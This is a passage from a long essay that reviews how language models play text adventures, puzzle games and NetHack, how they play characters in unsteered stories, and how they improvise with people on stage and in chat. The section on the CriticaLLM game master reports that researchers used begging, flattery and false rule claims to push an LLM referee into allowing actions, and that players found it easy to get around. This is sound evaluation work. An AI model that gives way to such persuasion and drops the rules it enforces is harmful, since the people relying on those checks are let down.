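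CrucibleBench is better at detecting when a model fails to change its plan, though its rule for this is crude. Its wrong-room count also detects some cases where a model loses track of the game's state. The benchmark has no measure of poor plans. A model that visits every room, talks to each character four times and never thinks of returning the ring would fail without triggering any of the three rules.

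A homemade game comes closer to distinguishing losing track of the game's state from reasoning badly. In *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games* (2026), the blogger James describes a puzzle in which turning a crank rotates a chamber, and the chamber's position determines which passages are open. The player first has to find the crank's handle in another room. The game has ten rooms and three keys, which is tiny by Infocom's standards.

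James's scaffold keeps a map and an inventory for the model. It also makes the model write down hypotheses about how the world works, predict which action would test them best, and revise them after seeing the result. James reported in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* (June 2026) that models still failed and drew the wrong conclusions about the puzzle, and that some got through the rotating chamber only by luck. This suggests that the problem was poor reasoning more than losing track of the game state. Losing track could still have contributed, because the model updates the map itself and could enter something false.

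ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) found both planning problems in another set of unfamiliar games. These are abstract turn-based puzzles without stories, and they don't tell the player the goal. In one game, the player has to dip a container in paint to reproduce a pattern in the corner of the screen. By step 6, Claude Opus 4.7 knew how to rotate the container and had seen how to dip it, but it never combined the two actions into a plan. In another game, it found the right way to rotate and place shapes by step 23, but it had misunderstood what the shapes were supposed to form and was still being misled by false signs of progress at step 60. It scored 0% on both games.

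The models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Sokoban and Pong. A model that mistakes a game for Tetris may spend a long time trying to complete rows that don't matter. Someone who saw only the moves might think it had forgotten the rules.

Repeated play can test more directly whether a model learns from failure. Epoch AI, a research group, had models play part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a cooperative card game about exploring a wilderness, up to 30 times in a row. It told them that only the last fifth of the games would count and encouraged them to take notes. In results from July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over the 30 games and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. An average person would also play badly at first, but would presumably have changed something by the thirtieth attempt. It is unclear from the scores alone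 whether the models wrote poor notes or failed to act on good ones.

A cleaner experiment would copy a run at the point where the model gets stuck. One copy would receive a correct map and inventory, another a hint about the solution, and a third only a message that its last ten actions had achieved nothing. A fourth would continue unchanged to show whether the model would have succeeded anyway. If only the map and inventory helped, the model had probably lost track of where it was or what it had. If the message alone was enough, the model was already able to make a better plan and only needed a prompt to do so.

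### From zero to a hundred per cent

Models improved quickly in the second half of 2026. In August, *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* reported the first solution of the game with the crank. The model used a scaffold that had it form and test hypotheses. Earlier models had failed with similar help, so better reasoning was probably responsible, though the scaffold had also been revised several times.

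ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a much larger improvement. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It turned what it learned about each game into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for recording the state and planning moves. The rules and the record address both lost state and poor plans, because a player who has both correct can work out the result of a move before making it.

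By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Smaller and cheaper models scored far lower, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%, so the high scores don't apply to every new model that a company might put in a game.

*Earthborne Rangers* also looks less difficult now. Epoch AI reports that, since GPT-6 Astra, the best models have on average played better than the median human. This higher skill doesn't by itself show that a model improves from one game to the next.

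The longest game that a model has won is probably NetHack, a dungeon game drawn in text characters in which death is permanent. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra's win on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 game turns. It was Astra's third attempt, and it had come close on its first. In January, Kenny had watched other models struggle with the game and concluded that a model would need a carefully handmade scaffold to win. Astra wrote its own scaffold, storing its memories in files and using code for the tedious parts of play. It could also consult the game's source code.

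NetHack creates a new dungeon for every game, so Astra couldn't have won by remembering a sequence of moves. It had to pursue one goal through thousands of decisions and recover when they went badly. One win in three attempts, by one model with access to the source code, is too little to estimate how often it would win, but it shows that a current model can pursue a goal for far longer than the 500 steps of TextQuests.

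The win is weaker evidence of how well Astra remembers things unaided, because it had files and programs to rely on. But Astra wrote these without help, so they are also evidence of its ability. A model that draws its own map of the maze in *Zork I* should get credit for thinking of it, as a person would.

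## Do models take the initiative, or wait?

GPT-6 Astra pursued one goal through more than 37,000 turns of NetHack, but someone had given it that goal. In an improvised game, nobody sets the next task, so players have to decide for themselves when to act. In the largest experiment on this question, from September 2026, the models' characters made demands, argued and refused, but they rarely did anything that settled the story. Nobody has given people the same test, so the experiment can't show whether they would do better.

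### Four kinds of initiative

People use the word "initiative" for at least four things, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. At the country inn, they might look like this:

- **Advancing the plot** means bringing the story closer to an outcome. The game master has the thief come back for the candle while Ines is in the cellar.
- **Adding new material** means inventing something the story didn't have before, such as the green wax on the kitchen floor.
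- **Pressing a character's own goal** means acting on what the character wants. Ines picks the lock before anyone suggests it.
- **Resisting a partner** means refusing another character's wishes when one's own character would. The innkeeper won't let Ines search the guests' rooms, however politely she asks.

These can conflict. For example, an innkeeper who resists well may stall the plot, and a game master who keeps adding clues may prevent anyone from solving the theft.

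### Forty stories without a director

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what characters do when nobody steers the plot. They took 20 short stories from English-language magazines and 20 unpublished scripts for Chinese short dramas, and stopped each one 50% to 70% of the way through. A language model then played the main characters from that point, and the researchers compared the result with the author's ending. They tested the models beforehand and found no sign that any of them knew the texts.

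Another model had written a persona for each main character, based on the first part of the story, to describe the character to the model playing it. Each persona covered the character's traits, manner of speaking, relationships, secrets and abilities, along with a long-term motivation and a current goal. Sela, for example, is a shopkeeper's daughter in a town that has pumped its lake dry. She investigates persistently and wants to bring back the water.

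Separate models ran the world. One selected who was in each scene and who acted next, worked out the consequences, and played the minor characters. Appointments fell due and the groundwater kept sinking whatever the characters did, but no part of the software pushed the story towards an ending. A referee stopped the replay when the central tension was resolved, every goal had succeeded or failed for good, or two rounds in a row changed nothing important. Otherwise it ended after a set number of rounds, 40 at most.

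Six models replayed every story once, which made 240 replays. All six date from 2026 and already have successors.

### Caspar refuses to leave Nell

A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, went through the replays and listed 3,846 decisions in which a character faced a choice with consequences. It placed each action on a five-step scale of how hard the character pushed:

1. **Yield:** back down or comply.
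2. **Hold:** wait, watch or put off acting.
3. **Press:** pursue a goal by ordinary means, such as asking or negotiating.
4. **Oppose:** openly refuse, accuse or demand.
5. **Cross:** cross a line by force, threats, theft or deception.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated every decision without the persona. The prompt kept the character's name, location and factual memories, and the story so far, but replaced the description with "You are a character in this story." The model's **default** is what it did under this prompt.

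In one story, Caspar Wick and Nell Sorrel have finished a job at a manor and want to collect their pay and leave. The owner, Lady Isolde Varne, keeps the front door shut and orders her servant to put them in separate rooms. GPT-5.5 played the main characters, and the test of Caspar's next action went as follows:

1. The judge read Caspar's persona and the situation, but not what he did. Caspar values protecting a companion in danger above his own comfort, so the judge decided that "oppose" fitted him. It could have added a neighbouring step if the persona clearly supported one, but it didn't.
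2. It labelled what Caspar did in the replay. He refused to be parted from Nell, which is "oppose".
3. It labelled the default. Without the persona, Caspar walked towards the room he had been sent to while looking for exits, which is "press".

Let I be the set of steps that fit the persona, y the step the character took, and y⁰ the default. Over many decisions,

Adherence = Pr(y ∈ I)

Efficacy = Pr(y ∈ I and y⁰ ≠ y)

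**Adherence** is how often the action fits the persona. **Efficacy** is how often the action fits the persona and also differs from what the model does without it. Caspar's refusal counts towards both. If GPT-5.5 had also refused without the persona, the refusal would have counted only towards adherence.

The first three columns of the table cover the 2,824 decisions by characters who passed an interview about who they were. The last two give the number of replays out of 40.

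| Model | Adherence | Efficacy | Default fitted the persona | Standstills | Goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 17% | 74% | 24 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 16% | 73% | 24 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 7% | 81% | 17 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 18% | 74% | 22 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 16% | 72% | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84% | 16% | 74% | 15 | 2 |

In about three out of four decisions, the model's default choice already fitted the persona, so high adherence is weak evidence that the model is following the persona.

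That agreement is less remarkable than it looks, because "press" was the best fit at 53% of decisions, so a model that always pressed would have been right at least half the time. The default also wasn't free of the persona's influence. By the time Caspar refused, the model could read twelve rounds of him acting in character, and it could have continued in the same way without the description. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat efficacy as a lower limit on how often the persona changed the action, and adherence as an upper limit. For Claude Sonnet 5, the true figure could be between 16% and 83%.

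The defaults were somewhat cautious. In one of every six decisions, the default was weaker than the step that best fitted the character, and in one of every ten it was stronger.

### Seven goals in 240 replays

Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. Another 118 stalled, 102 ran out of rounds, and 13 ended some other way, for example with a goal permanently lost. By contrast, 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central tension. In one script, a secretary is offered a deal that would save her cousin. In the original story she accepts, and two years later she is engaged to the other party. In all six models' replays, she neither accepts nor refuses.

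However, the figures of seven and 39 come from different measures. The referee decided whether a replay had achieved a goal, while an original counted as resolved if the judge gave it 6 or 7 out of 7 for how settled the central tension was. By the judge's score, 44 of the 240 replays (18%) were resolved, compared with 98% of the originals, so the gap is still very large.

Personas made some difference. GPT-5.5 also replayed all 40 stories without personas, and none of the replays achieved a goal or scored 6 or 7, while four of the originals, which had personas, scored 6 or 7. The replays also resembled each other more than the originals did, most clearly in mood, as the originals' final moods differed much more.

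### Are the models passive?

The characters were rarely passive at their decisions. The step that fitted the character best was "press" or stronger 89% of the time, and few actions fell short of it. Even if all of those were a "yield" or a "hold", at least 82% of all actions were "press" or stronger. But the judge had instructions to leave out routine waiting, so this figure doesn't measure how much time the characters spent doing nothing between decisions.

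The manor shows how a story can stall while everyone in it is busy. In round 13, Isolde gives orders, her servant blocks the way, and Caspar refuses to move without Nell. All three pursue their goals and resist each other convincingly, but at the end of the round Caspar and Nell are still indoors and unpaid. To break the deadlock, someone would have to do something that can't be undone, such as smashing a window or handing over the money.

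The models held back from the most drastic actions. When "cross" was the best fit, the characters chose a milder action 20% of the time, compared with 3% for "press". Part of that difference arises because "cross" is the top of the scale, so any other choice is milder. GPT-5.5 held back most often, 36% of the time.

The original stories are a hard standard to meet, because a writer can plan an ending and a magazine is unlikely to buy a story without a resolution. People improvising together would therefore resolve their plots less often than published stories do. This doesn't undermine the evidence about the models, because each story had at least one good resolution available from the point where it stopped, and six models from different companies usually failed to find any.

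A group of human players might have stalled too, and without that baseline the experiment can't show that models take less initiative than people do. It can still show that the models' defaults were a little more cautious than the characters, but that comparison depends on a reliable judgement of what each character would do. The three researchers who checked a sample agreed with each other only moderately (0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the judge agreed with their majority about as well (0.54).

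The standstill rule also cut some replays short by ending them after only two rounds without an important change. In a third round, somebody might have tried the window. Waiting longer could have prevented some of the 118 standstills, but it wouldn't have affected the other 122 replays. Only 20 of those reached any kind of settlement, though a higher limit on rounds might have helped the rest.

The instructions may have encouraged caution as well. They allowed the model to hesitate or wait if the character would really do that, and included the line "Never add drama for its own sake." Zhang and colleagues didn't try other wording. In NCP-Bench, the test based on film plots, Ma and colleagues instructed the narrators to put the plot first. Even so, none of the 19 runs in which GPT-4o-mini and a cooperative player reached turn 100 had brought about everything the story required. This is some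 evidence that instructions aren't the whole explanation, but only weak evidence about the much newer models in ANIMASK.

### Staying in character and acting in character

The models remembered who they were playing, so forgetting doesn't explain why the characters stalled. At five points in each replay, Zhang and colleagues interviewed every main character in a separate copy of the conversation, so the answers couldn't affect the story. Each character answered nine questions about their knowledge, relationships and traits. Every model averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100, and scores typically didn't fall as the replay went on.

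A model can express a persona well in interviews and still not act on it. Claude Sonnet 5 played Isolde, the lady of the manor, whose persona puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. In character, it said so in every interview and scored 100 for her traits. But when the persona called for force in a later decision, it chose a more cautious option, the same one it chose without the persona.

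Zhang and colleagues report almost no correlation between a character's trait score and efficacy. That is a weak test, because a character who resembles the model's default can act in character with an efficacy of zero. Adherence is a better measure, and it leads to the same conclusion. In four of the six models, characters who failed the interview test acted in keeping with their personas at least as often as those who passed. An interview can therefore show that a model knows its character, but it is a poor guide to what the character will do. For example, a model playing Ines might say that she can't resist a locked door, but then spend the evening chatting in the bar.

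Acting in character also depends on when the scene takes place. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the same question to a character at several stages of a novel. In one example, a former bully asks Harry Potter for help ten years later. The expected answer is a refusal early in the series, hesitation in the middle, and agreement near the end. The main test has 1,754 such situations for 25 characters. All six models did best when given an outline of how the character had changed so far. They scored 2.2 to 8.4 points higher, out of 100, than with the next-best kind of background, such as chapter summaries or passages from the book. The outlines came from much the same procedure as the expected answers, which may account for some of the advantage.

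This exposes a problem with ANIMASK's personas. They stayed fixed during a replay, except for the character's current goal and a growing set of notes on recent events, but many stories end because somebody changes. If Isolde relented and opened the door, the story would be over, but the judge would probably mark her action as out of character. Zhang and colleagues didn't apply the decision test to the stories' original endings, so we can't tell how often the original characters stayed within their descriptions.

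### Plot progress per turn

NCP-Bench records how many of a film's plot steps each run completes, so it allows a direct measure of how fast a story moves. Dividing the average percentage of plot steps completed by the average number of turns gives these results:

| Narrator | Plot completed | Average turns | Points per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.9% | 32.9 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.6% | 24.8 | 0.43 |
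| Qwen3-235B | 13.2% | 16.8 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.4% | 15.9 | 0.97 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 12.1% | 7.9 | 1.53 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 10.3% | 2.9 | 3.56 |

Measured by plot progress per turn, Kimi-K2.5 appears to be nearly twelve times as fast as GPT-5.2, although it usually contradicted itself by the third turn. This measure overstates the pace of models that fail early, because the first plot step tends to come quickly and they never reach the slower part of the story. On *Iron Man*, Grok failed on turn 2 and GPT-5.2 on turn 73, both after completing one step out of 13. Grok therefore scored 3.8 percentage points per turn and GPT-5.2 scored 0.1.

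The comparison between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 is more reliable. DeepSeek completed more of the plot in less than half as many turns, so its lead doesn't depend on dividing by a small number.

Speed also depends on what the narrator is trying to do. The human author who narrated *Iron Man* managed 5.3 points per turn when trying to finish the plot, but only 0.4 when trying to avoid contradictions. A slow narrator may therefore be being cautious or may have no idea what should happen next, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

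A fairer measure would be the percentage of the plot each model had completed by turn 20, with failed runs counted at the point where they stopped, so that failing early would not improve a model's score.

### Forcing the plot on the players

A game master can also take too much initiative. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) borrow a model of initiative from management research in *Position*, a paper about AI assistants that act without being asked. The model has fixed duties at its centre, where departing from the rules does harm. People welcome initiative in the area around those duties because mistakes there are easy to correct, and anything beyond that area is overreach. For a game master, the rules and the world state would be the fixed centre. Inventing a thief or a patch of wax would fall in the area where initiative is welcome, and deciding what Ines does would be overreach.

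Players call this kind of overreach "railroading" because the story runs on rails whatever they do. Some of the failures in NCP-Bench are railroading, such as the narrator that deleted a message the player had just sent. In a run based on *Zombieland*, the player's character, Tallahassee, hadn't yet met Columbus. The narrator put Columbus in the passenger seat and said the two had been driving together for a few days. The plot moved forward, but the player lost the chance to play the meeting and decide whether to let Columbus into the car. The narrator had been instructed to put the plot ahead of the player, which made this more likely.

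But overriding the player didn't make the story go faster. GPT-5.2, which ignored the player most often, also completed the least of the plot. A game master can finish the plot without ignoring the player, as the human author did in *Iron Man*.

### Does prompting help?

The obvious remedy for a player that waits too much is to instruct it to act. Joshi, Ajmeri and O'Hara (2025) tried this in *Towards LLM-Agents That Play Dungeons & Dragons Using Iterative Prompting*, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024. Three copies of the model played adventurers hired by a brewer to clear rats from his cellar, and a fourth was the game master.

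The adventurers began with a brief description of the situation and separate personal goals. The researchers read the transcript after each run, edited the instructions and tried again. They labelled by hand whether each action advanced the task, whether the players were working together, and whether the action fitted the story.

After the edits, the first player's useful actions rose from 2.4 to 5.1 per run, and actions that didn't advance the task fell from 3.0 to 1.9. (These are averages of the middle half of the runs.) The other two players improved in the same way. But when Joshi and colleagues ran the final instructions ten more times without changing them, the first player's unhelpful actions rose to 4.5, more than at the start, while its useful ones rose only to 5.9. The player was doing more of everything, and much of the apparent improvement in focus had gone. The same style of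 instructions did better in a new adventure about a walrus's missing child, with 7.5 useful actions and 1.8 unhelpful ones.

It is hard to attribute the results to the wording of the prompts, because the edits also changed the game. Joshi and colleagues replaced the three personal goals with a single instruction to collaborate on the brewer's task. Before that, a character who wanted something else would pursue her own goal, which could be labeled a failure to progress. The edited notes for the game master also stated, as a fact about the scenario, that the players would plan only briefly before going down to the basement, so players who then went there were doing what the notes said they would do.

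So instructions can get a small model to advance a plot that someone else has chosen, but the experiment can't show whether they make the model better at deciding for itself what its character should do next. To test that, the researchers would have to change only a general instruction, such as "act when nobody else does", and keep the personal goals and the game master's notes the same.

### When two models meet

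How well a model resists its partner depends on the partner as well as the model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one speaker assigned to each side. Models debated either copies of themselves or different models.

When copies of the same model talked to each other, they tended to end up in a characteristic style, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call this an attractor, a state that conversations keep settling into. The styles still emerged when neither speaker had a side to defend. Ko and Geiping also mention an extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. In over 90% of conversations, copies of Claude Opus 4 talking freely moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols.

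To measure how far one model pulled another, they converted each final message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style. Let a be where a model ends up against its own copy, b where its partner ends up against its own copy, and m where the model ends up when the two debate each other. The pull towards the partner is

α = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

On a scale from 0 (no movement toward the partner's usual style) to 1 (movement all the way to it), GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.27. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, which would be a nuisance in a game where players try to stay in the scene. The models changed even more in ways unrelated to their partner's style, though some of that was probably ordinary variation between debates.

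A model's style doesn't show whether it is giving way, so Ko and Geiping also had the models rate their own positions after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards the middle, whichever side they had, while Grok 4.1 kept to an extreme position throughout. All these models are now old, and debating differs from playing a character who guards a cellar door. Still, an innkeeper played by one of the models that drifted might well start by refusing Ines and end by lending her the keys.

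Caspar and Isolde didn't soften in this way. They had detailed personas and something to lose, whereas the debaters had only a side to argue. But GPT-5.5 played both characters, and every other replay in ANIMASK also used one model for all the main characters. Some of the standstills could occur because the characters share one model's habits. Giving Isolde and Caspar to different models would test this, and giving Caspar to a person would show whether one determined player can get the door open.

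## How well do models improvise with people?

In ANIMASK, models played only with other models. Play with people tests different things, because a human partner can rescue a weak line, break a deadlock or wander from the plot. In experiments so far, models have supplied many usable lines and some very good ones, but people mostly decided when the model spoke, which lines to keep and where the story went. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

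### An actor with an earpiece

Improbotics is a theatre company in which some of the human actors speak lines written by a computer. *Improbotics* (Mathewson and Mirowski, 2018) describes the company's early show, an imitation game based on Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by seeing whether people can tell it from a person. Every performer wore headphones, so the audience couldn't see who was receiving lines. Some performers made up their own lines, a "Puppet" repeated what a hidden colleague typed, and a "Cyborg" repeated lines from a chatbot. Each scene started from an audience suggestion and lasted three to six minutes. At the end, the audience voted on who was who.

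The chatbot was a small neural network trained on film subtitles. It couldn't hear the scene, so an operator backstage typed a line of context. The chatbot wrote ten possible replies, and the software displayed the four it ranked highest. The operator could send any of them to the Cyborg's headphones, or reject them all and type something else.

Choosing from a list makes a chatbot look better than it is. If each line is usable with probability p, and the lines are independent, the chance that at least one of k lines is usable is

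1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each of a chatbot's replies has a 20% chance of being usable (p = 0.2), four independent replies (k = 4) would include at least one usable line 59% of the time, so the audience could hear a usable line that often. The real gain is smaller because a chatbot's replies to the same context tend to resemble each other.

Even with this help, the chatbot's lines usually fitted the topic better than the story. If the operator typed "ship" and "pirate", it would probably write about seafaring and sword fights, but it didn't keep track of how the characters were related or what they wanted. Mathewson and Mirowski contrast this with an older improvisation game, Actor's Nightmare, in which one actor reads a single character's lines from an unrelated play. Those lines are consistent with each other but unrelated to the scene.

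Performers found the Cyborg hard work. One compared it to "a very new improvisor with strange impulses". Another said that people had to carry the story because the Cyborg rarely brought back important characters or objects. Some thought the extra effort made them better improvisers, since they had to listen more closely and couldn't rely on their partner.

The audience vote was a poor test of the chatbot, and Mathewson and Mirowski say that an attentive audience could work out the answer fairly easily. Typing mistakes gave performers away, as when one got stuck in the "dessert". Pauses did too, because the system typically took more than two seconds to respond, while people in conversation often leave gaps of only 0.2 seconds. Performers also confused the audience on purpose by acting like machines. In two of six London shows, some people mistook an actor with no outside help for the Cyborg,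 which reflects the actor's skill more than the chatbot's.

### A month at the Fringe

In 2023 the company performed 26 shows at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe, with 20 improvisers and more than 1,750 people in the audience. It now used three large language models: ChatGPT 3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all long superseded. Branch, Mirowski and colleagues (2024), in *Designing and Evaluating Dialogue LLMs for Co-Creative Improvised Theatre*, explain how a line reached the stage:

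1. A microphone picked up the dialogue, and speech-recognition software turned it into text, with many errors.
2. An operator typed in what the microphone missed, such as who was speaking and what the situation was.
3. The three models continuously wrote possible replies.
4. A curator read these on a tablet and picked one, without knowing which model had written it.
5. A computer voice read the line into the Cyborg's earpiece. The Cyborg waited for an opening, then spoke it with an actor's tone and gestures.

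In some games, a small robot delivered the line instead.

In one scene, Paul brings a date home to meet his parents, and the audience has suggested ketchup soup. The Cyborg, playing the date, calls the soup "warming, comforting, and perfect for a cozy night in". Later the date says she can already tell where Paul gets his hospitality from. The second line is good improvising because it accepts the awful soup, flatters the mother, and is what a nervous guest might say. The models also wrote many other lines that the audience never heard.

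The operator also supplied much of the conflict. Earlier chatbots had been funny because they made no sense, but the new models gave such reasonable answers that some scenes lost their humour, so the company added buttons such as "more snarky" and "more punny". In a couples' therapy scene, it helped to tell the model to save the relationship by pointing out the partner's flaws to the therapist, which a human improviser would be expected to think of without a prompt.

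Curators picked lines from all three models about equally often, relative to how many lines each model wrote. This doesn't show that the models were equally good, because Branch and colleagues report that the curators didn't consistently choose the most fitting line. The curators had to follow the scene while reading a constant stream of late suggestions.

### A hero who doesn't have to lead

The company designed its games so that a show could succeed even when the AI failed. In Speed Dating, the robot met a series of suitors. A human improviser in the robot's role would gradually reveal a character with particular likes and dislikes that eventually matched one of the suitors. The AI couldn't keep its preferences consistent, so the fun came from its reactions to the actors' outlandish offers.

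Hero's Journey was the hardest game for the AI. The Cyborg began in a job nobody would want and had to reach a dream job, while four or five actors kept changing roles around it. The actors provided the obstacles and the allies and guided the Cyborg to its destination. Branch and colleagues describe the hero as "a relatively passive protagonist". The audience had paid for a comedy, so it made sense to design a game that would still work if the model had no plan. But because the models never had to lead, the game doesn't show whether they could take initiative, even when the ending was satisfying.

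The actors disagreed about how well the scenes went. One remembered a Hero's Journey scene in which the AI's lines were exactly right and kept the story moving, though the performer delivering them deserved much of the credit. Another called a long scene "a bit of a slog". An actor who played the Cyborg felt that the information needed to end the story was just out of the AI's reach, and was frustrated at not being allowed to supply it. Several said they had to do more of the work on plot and relationships themselves. The actors' survey had only 21 responses, so it shows the range of opinions better than how common each one was.

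About 9% of the audience also answered a survey. On scales from 0 to 100, they gave the AI an average of 33 for communicating naturally and 76 for being "ignorant of the scenes". Yet more than half said it responded to what was happening on stage. A reply can answer the last line and still miss the point of the scene, so both can be true.

When asked how the show had affected them, 37% of respondents said they were more excited about using AI tools for creativity, and 16% said they were more optimistic about robots as storytellers. Branch and colleagues later call the excited group the majority, but 37% is not a majority. Respondents could choose only one answer, so some may have held both opinions. Branch and colleagues do warn that the survey can't support statistical claims.

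### What a live audience can judge

In *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025), Mirowski, Branch and Mathewson argue that researchers should test computer-generated comedy on live audiences. People paid to rate jokes online often lack context and have little reason to care, whereas ticket buyers expect to laugh. A live show also tests timing, which raters can't judge from a transcript. Performers who had played the Cyborg believed that audiences preferred a line delivered quickly to a better one that came late.

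Audience laughter is hard to interpret. People may be laughing at the line, the actor's struggle to justify it, or the novelty of a robot on stage, as Mirowski and colleagues acknowledge for some earlier shows. Results from the imitation game are also hard to interpret. The game should get harder for audiences as models improve, but comedians have also learned to "sound like an AI", so the result depends on their acting.

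A better experiment would keep the actors, curator and delay the same, and secretly vary whether each scene's lines came from a model, a human improviser or an unrelated script. The Puppet came close to this in 2018, but its typist worked under different conditions and sometimes imitated a machine for fun.

At the 2024 Fringe, the company replaced the earpiece with augmented-reality glasses, which let the Cyborg read several lines and choose one. This removed the curator, but a person still chose the lines. Mirowski and colleagues see that as an advantage because they regard AI as a tool for comedians, not a rival. However, it seriously limits what the shows can tell us about whether a model can improvise by itself.

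### A story in a chat window

In a written game, no actor can save a line by delivering it well. Vidra, Kimron and colleagues, in the 2025 conference paper *Playing Along*, had people play "Yes! and…", a game in which players build a story by adding to each other's contributions, in a text chat. Some played with another person and some with an AI.

Outside raters scored the finished stories from 1 to 7 for novelty, value and surprise. Stories by a person and an AI scored about the same as stories by two people. In a separate test, people had difficulty telling the two kinds of story apart.

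In measurements of individual contributions, people scored higher on novelty than the AI players because they moved further from the previous turns. This was true for several models. But the AI players' contributions scored higher on surprise, and people who played with an AI were also more surprising than people who played with each other.

The stories were hard to tell apart, but the players' contributions differed. The human partner wrote part of every story and evidently played differently with an AI, perhaps to make sense of its odder suggestions, as the actors did on stage. A story written with an AI can therefore be as good as one by two people even if the AI contributed less than a person would have. Similar average ratings also can't prove that two groups of stories are equally good. To show that, the researchers would need to decide beforehand what difference is small enough to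 ignore, and rate enough stories to rule out a larger one.

Vidra and colleagues suggest that a model's tendency to make things up, or "hallucinate", can be an asset in this kind of play. That is true when the model adds new material, as a player should who hears that the boat is leaking and invents another hole. But a model that forgets two turns later that they are on a boat has also made something up, and the scene suffers.

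The game also suits language models in ways that a longer one doesn't. Its rule is to accept the last contribution and add something, so the model doesn't have to decide when to take the initiative. Agreeing readily with the other player is half of what the rule requires, though it is a weakness in a game master, who has to refuse the bazooka. A short exchange also can't show whether a model would remember the green candle wax an hour later, keep the thief's identity secret, or bring the story to an end.

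### Nine players and a referee

CriticaLLM, the automated game master from October 2026, requires much more of a model. It runs a complete adventure with three rooms to explore, fights and a final boss. The table shows more of its nine testers' answers to Berlaimont and colleagues, including their views on the referee, the second model that vets each action. The table combines "yes" with "rather yes" and "no" with "rather no".

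| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Was the story coherent? | 8 | 1 |
| Did you feel attached to the characters or the world? | 6 | 3 |
| Did your choices have an impact? | 3 | 6 |
| Did the game master understand what you intended? | 4 | 5 |
| Were there interesting surprises or twists? | 2 | 7 |
| Did it feel like playing with an intelligent agent? | 3 | 6 |
| Did you encounter strange behaviour? | 8 | 1 |
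| Were the referee's rejections legitimate? | 6 | 3 |
| Was it easy to get around the referee? | 6 | 3 |

Six of the nine players felt that their choices had little effect, and seven saw few surprises. These figures are very imprecise because the sample is so small. Even if the players were a random sample, six out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 30% to 93%. Nobody played the same adventure with a human game master, and some of the complaints might apply to a short dungeon with any game master.

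The complaint about choices still deserves attention, because the design gives good reason to expect it. Berlaimont and colleagues define coherence partly as following the plot the model wrote at the start, which neither the players nor the game master may change dramatically. If a player makes peace with the villain in the first room, the software has to limit how much that changes the plot.

Coherence conflicts with adapting to the players only if it requires following a planned story as well as staying consistent with what has happened. A game master has to keep what the players have already learned but can change almost anything else. When Griffin told his players there were three goblins, he departed from the printed adventure without contradicting himself. In a mystery, the thief's identity must also stay fixed for the clues to mean anything, but the thief can still run, confess or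 be caught in many different ways.

The system's short memory probably makes the problem worse. It keeps older events only as notes on squares of the map, so a broken chest stays broken. But if Ines promises early on to protect the innkeeper, that promise isn't tied to any square, and the system may have lost it by the time it matters.

The referee sometimes restricted players for bad reasons too. It stopped a female character from exploring alone because she was a girl, but let a male character do the same. It also forbade shooting an arrow at a ghost because ghosts aren't physical.

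At other times the referee was too lenient. Berlaimont and colleagues tried eleven kinds of persuasion on it, including begging, flattery and lying about the rules. They used ten prompts of each kind and repeated each prompt 20 times. The referee usually refused, although Llama 3.3 gave in much more often than Gemma 2. Yet six of the nine players found it easy to get around, perhaps because they could keep trying until something worked. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a better referee wouldn't by itself make the players' choices matter more.

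### Two hundred plots

A game master who runs many games also has to avoid telling the same story every time. Berlaimont and colleagues had each of four models write 200 opening plots with the same theme and main characters. They removed names and common words, then used software to turn each plot into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The similarity of two plots with lists a and b is

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

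which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The average was above 0.7 for every model. Gemma 2's plots were much less alike than those of Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small, and the villains varied more than the plots did.

One player wouldn't notice this. A story seems fresh if it differs from what that player has seen before, whereas repetition depends on what the model writes for everybody. Suppose that a model makes the innkeeper the thief in 80% of its games and chooses each of ten other suspects in 2%. Someone playing for the first time may be delighted by the innkeeper's confession. But the chance that two games have the same thief is

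0.8² + 10 × 0.02² ≈ 0.64

so two friends who compare their adventures will usually find that they solved the same crime.

The best-known evidence of such repetition comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which won a Best Paper Award at the AI conference NeurIPS (Allen School, 2026). The researchers gave models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 replies per request from each model. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. If this carries over to games, switching to another company's model may not produce a very different adventure.

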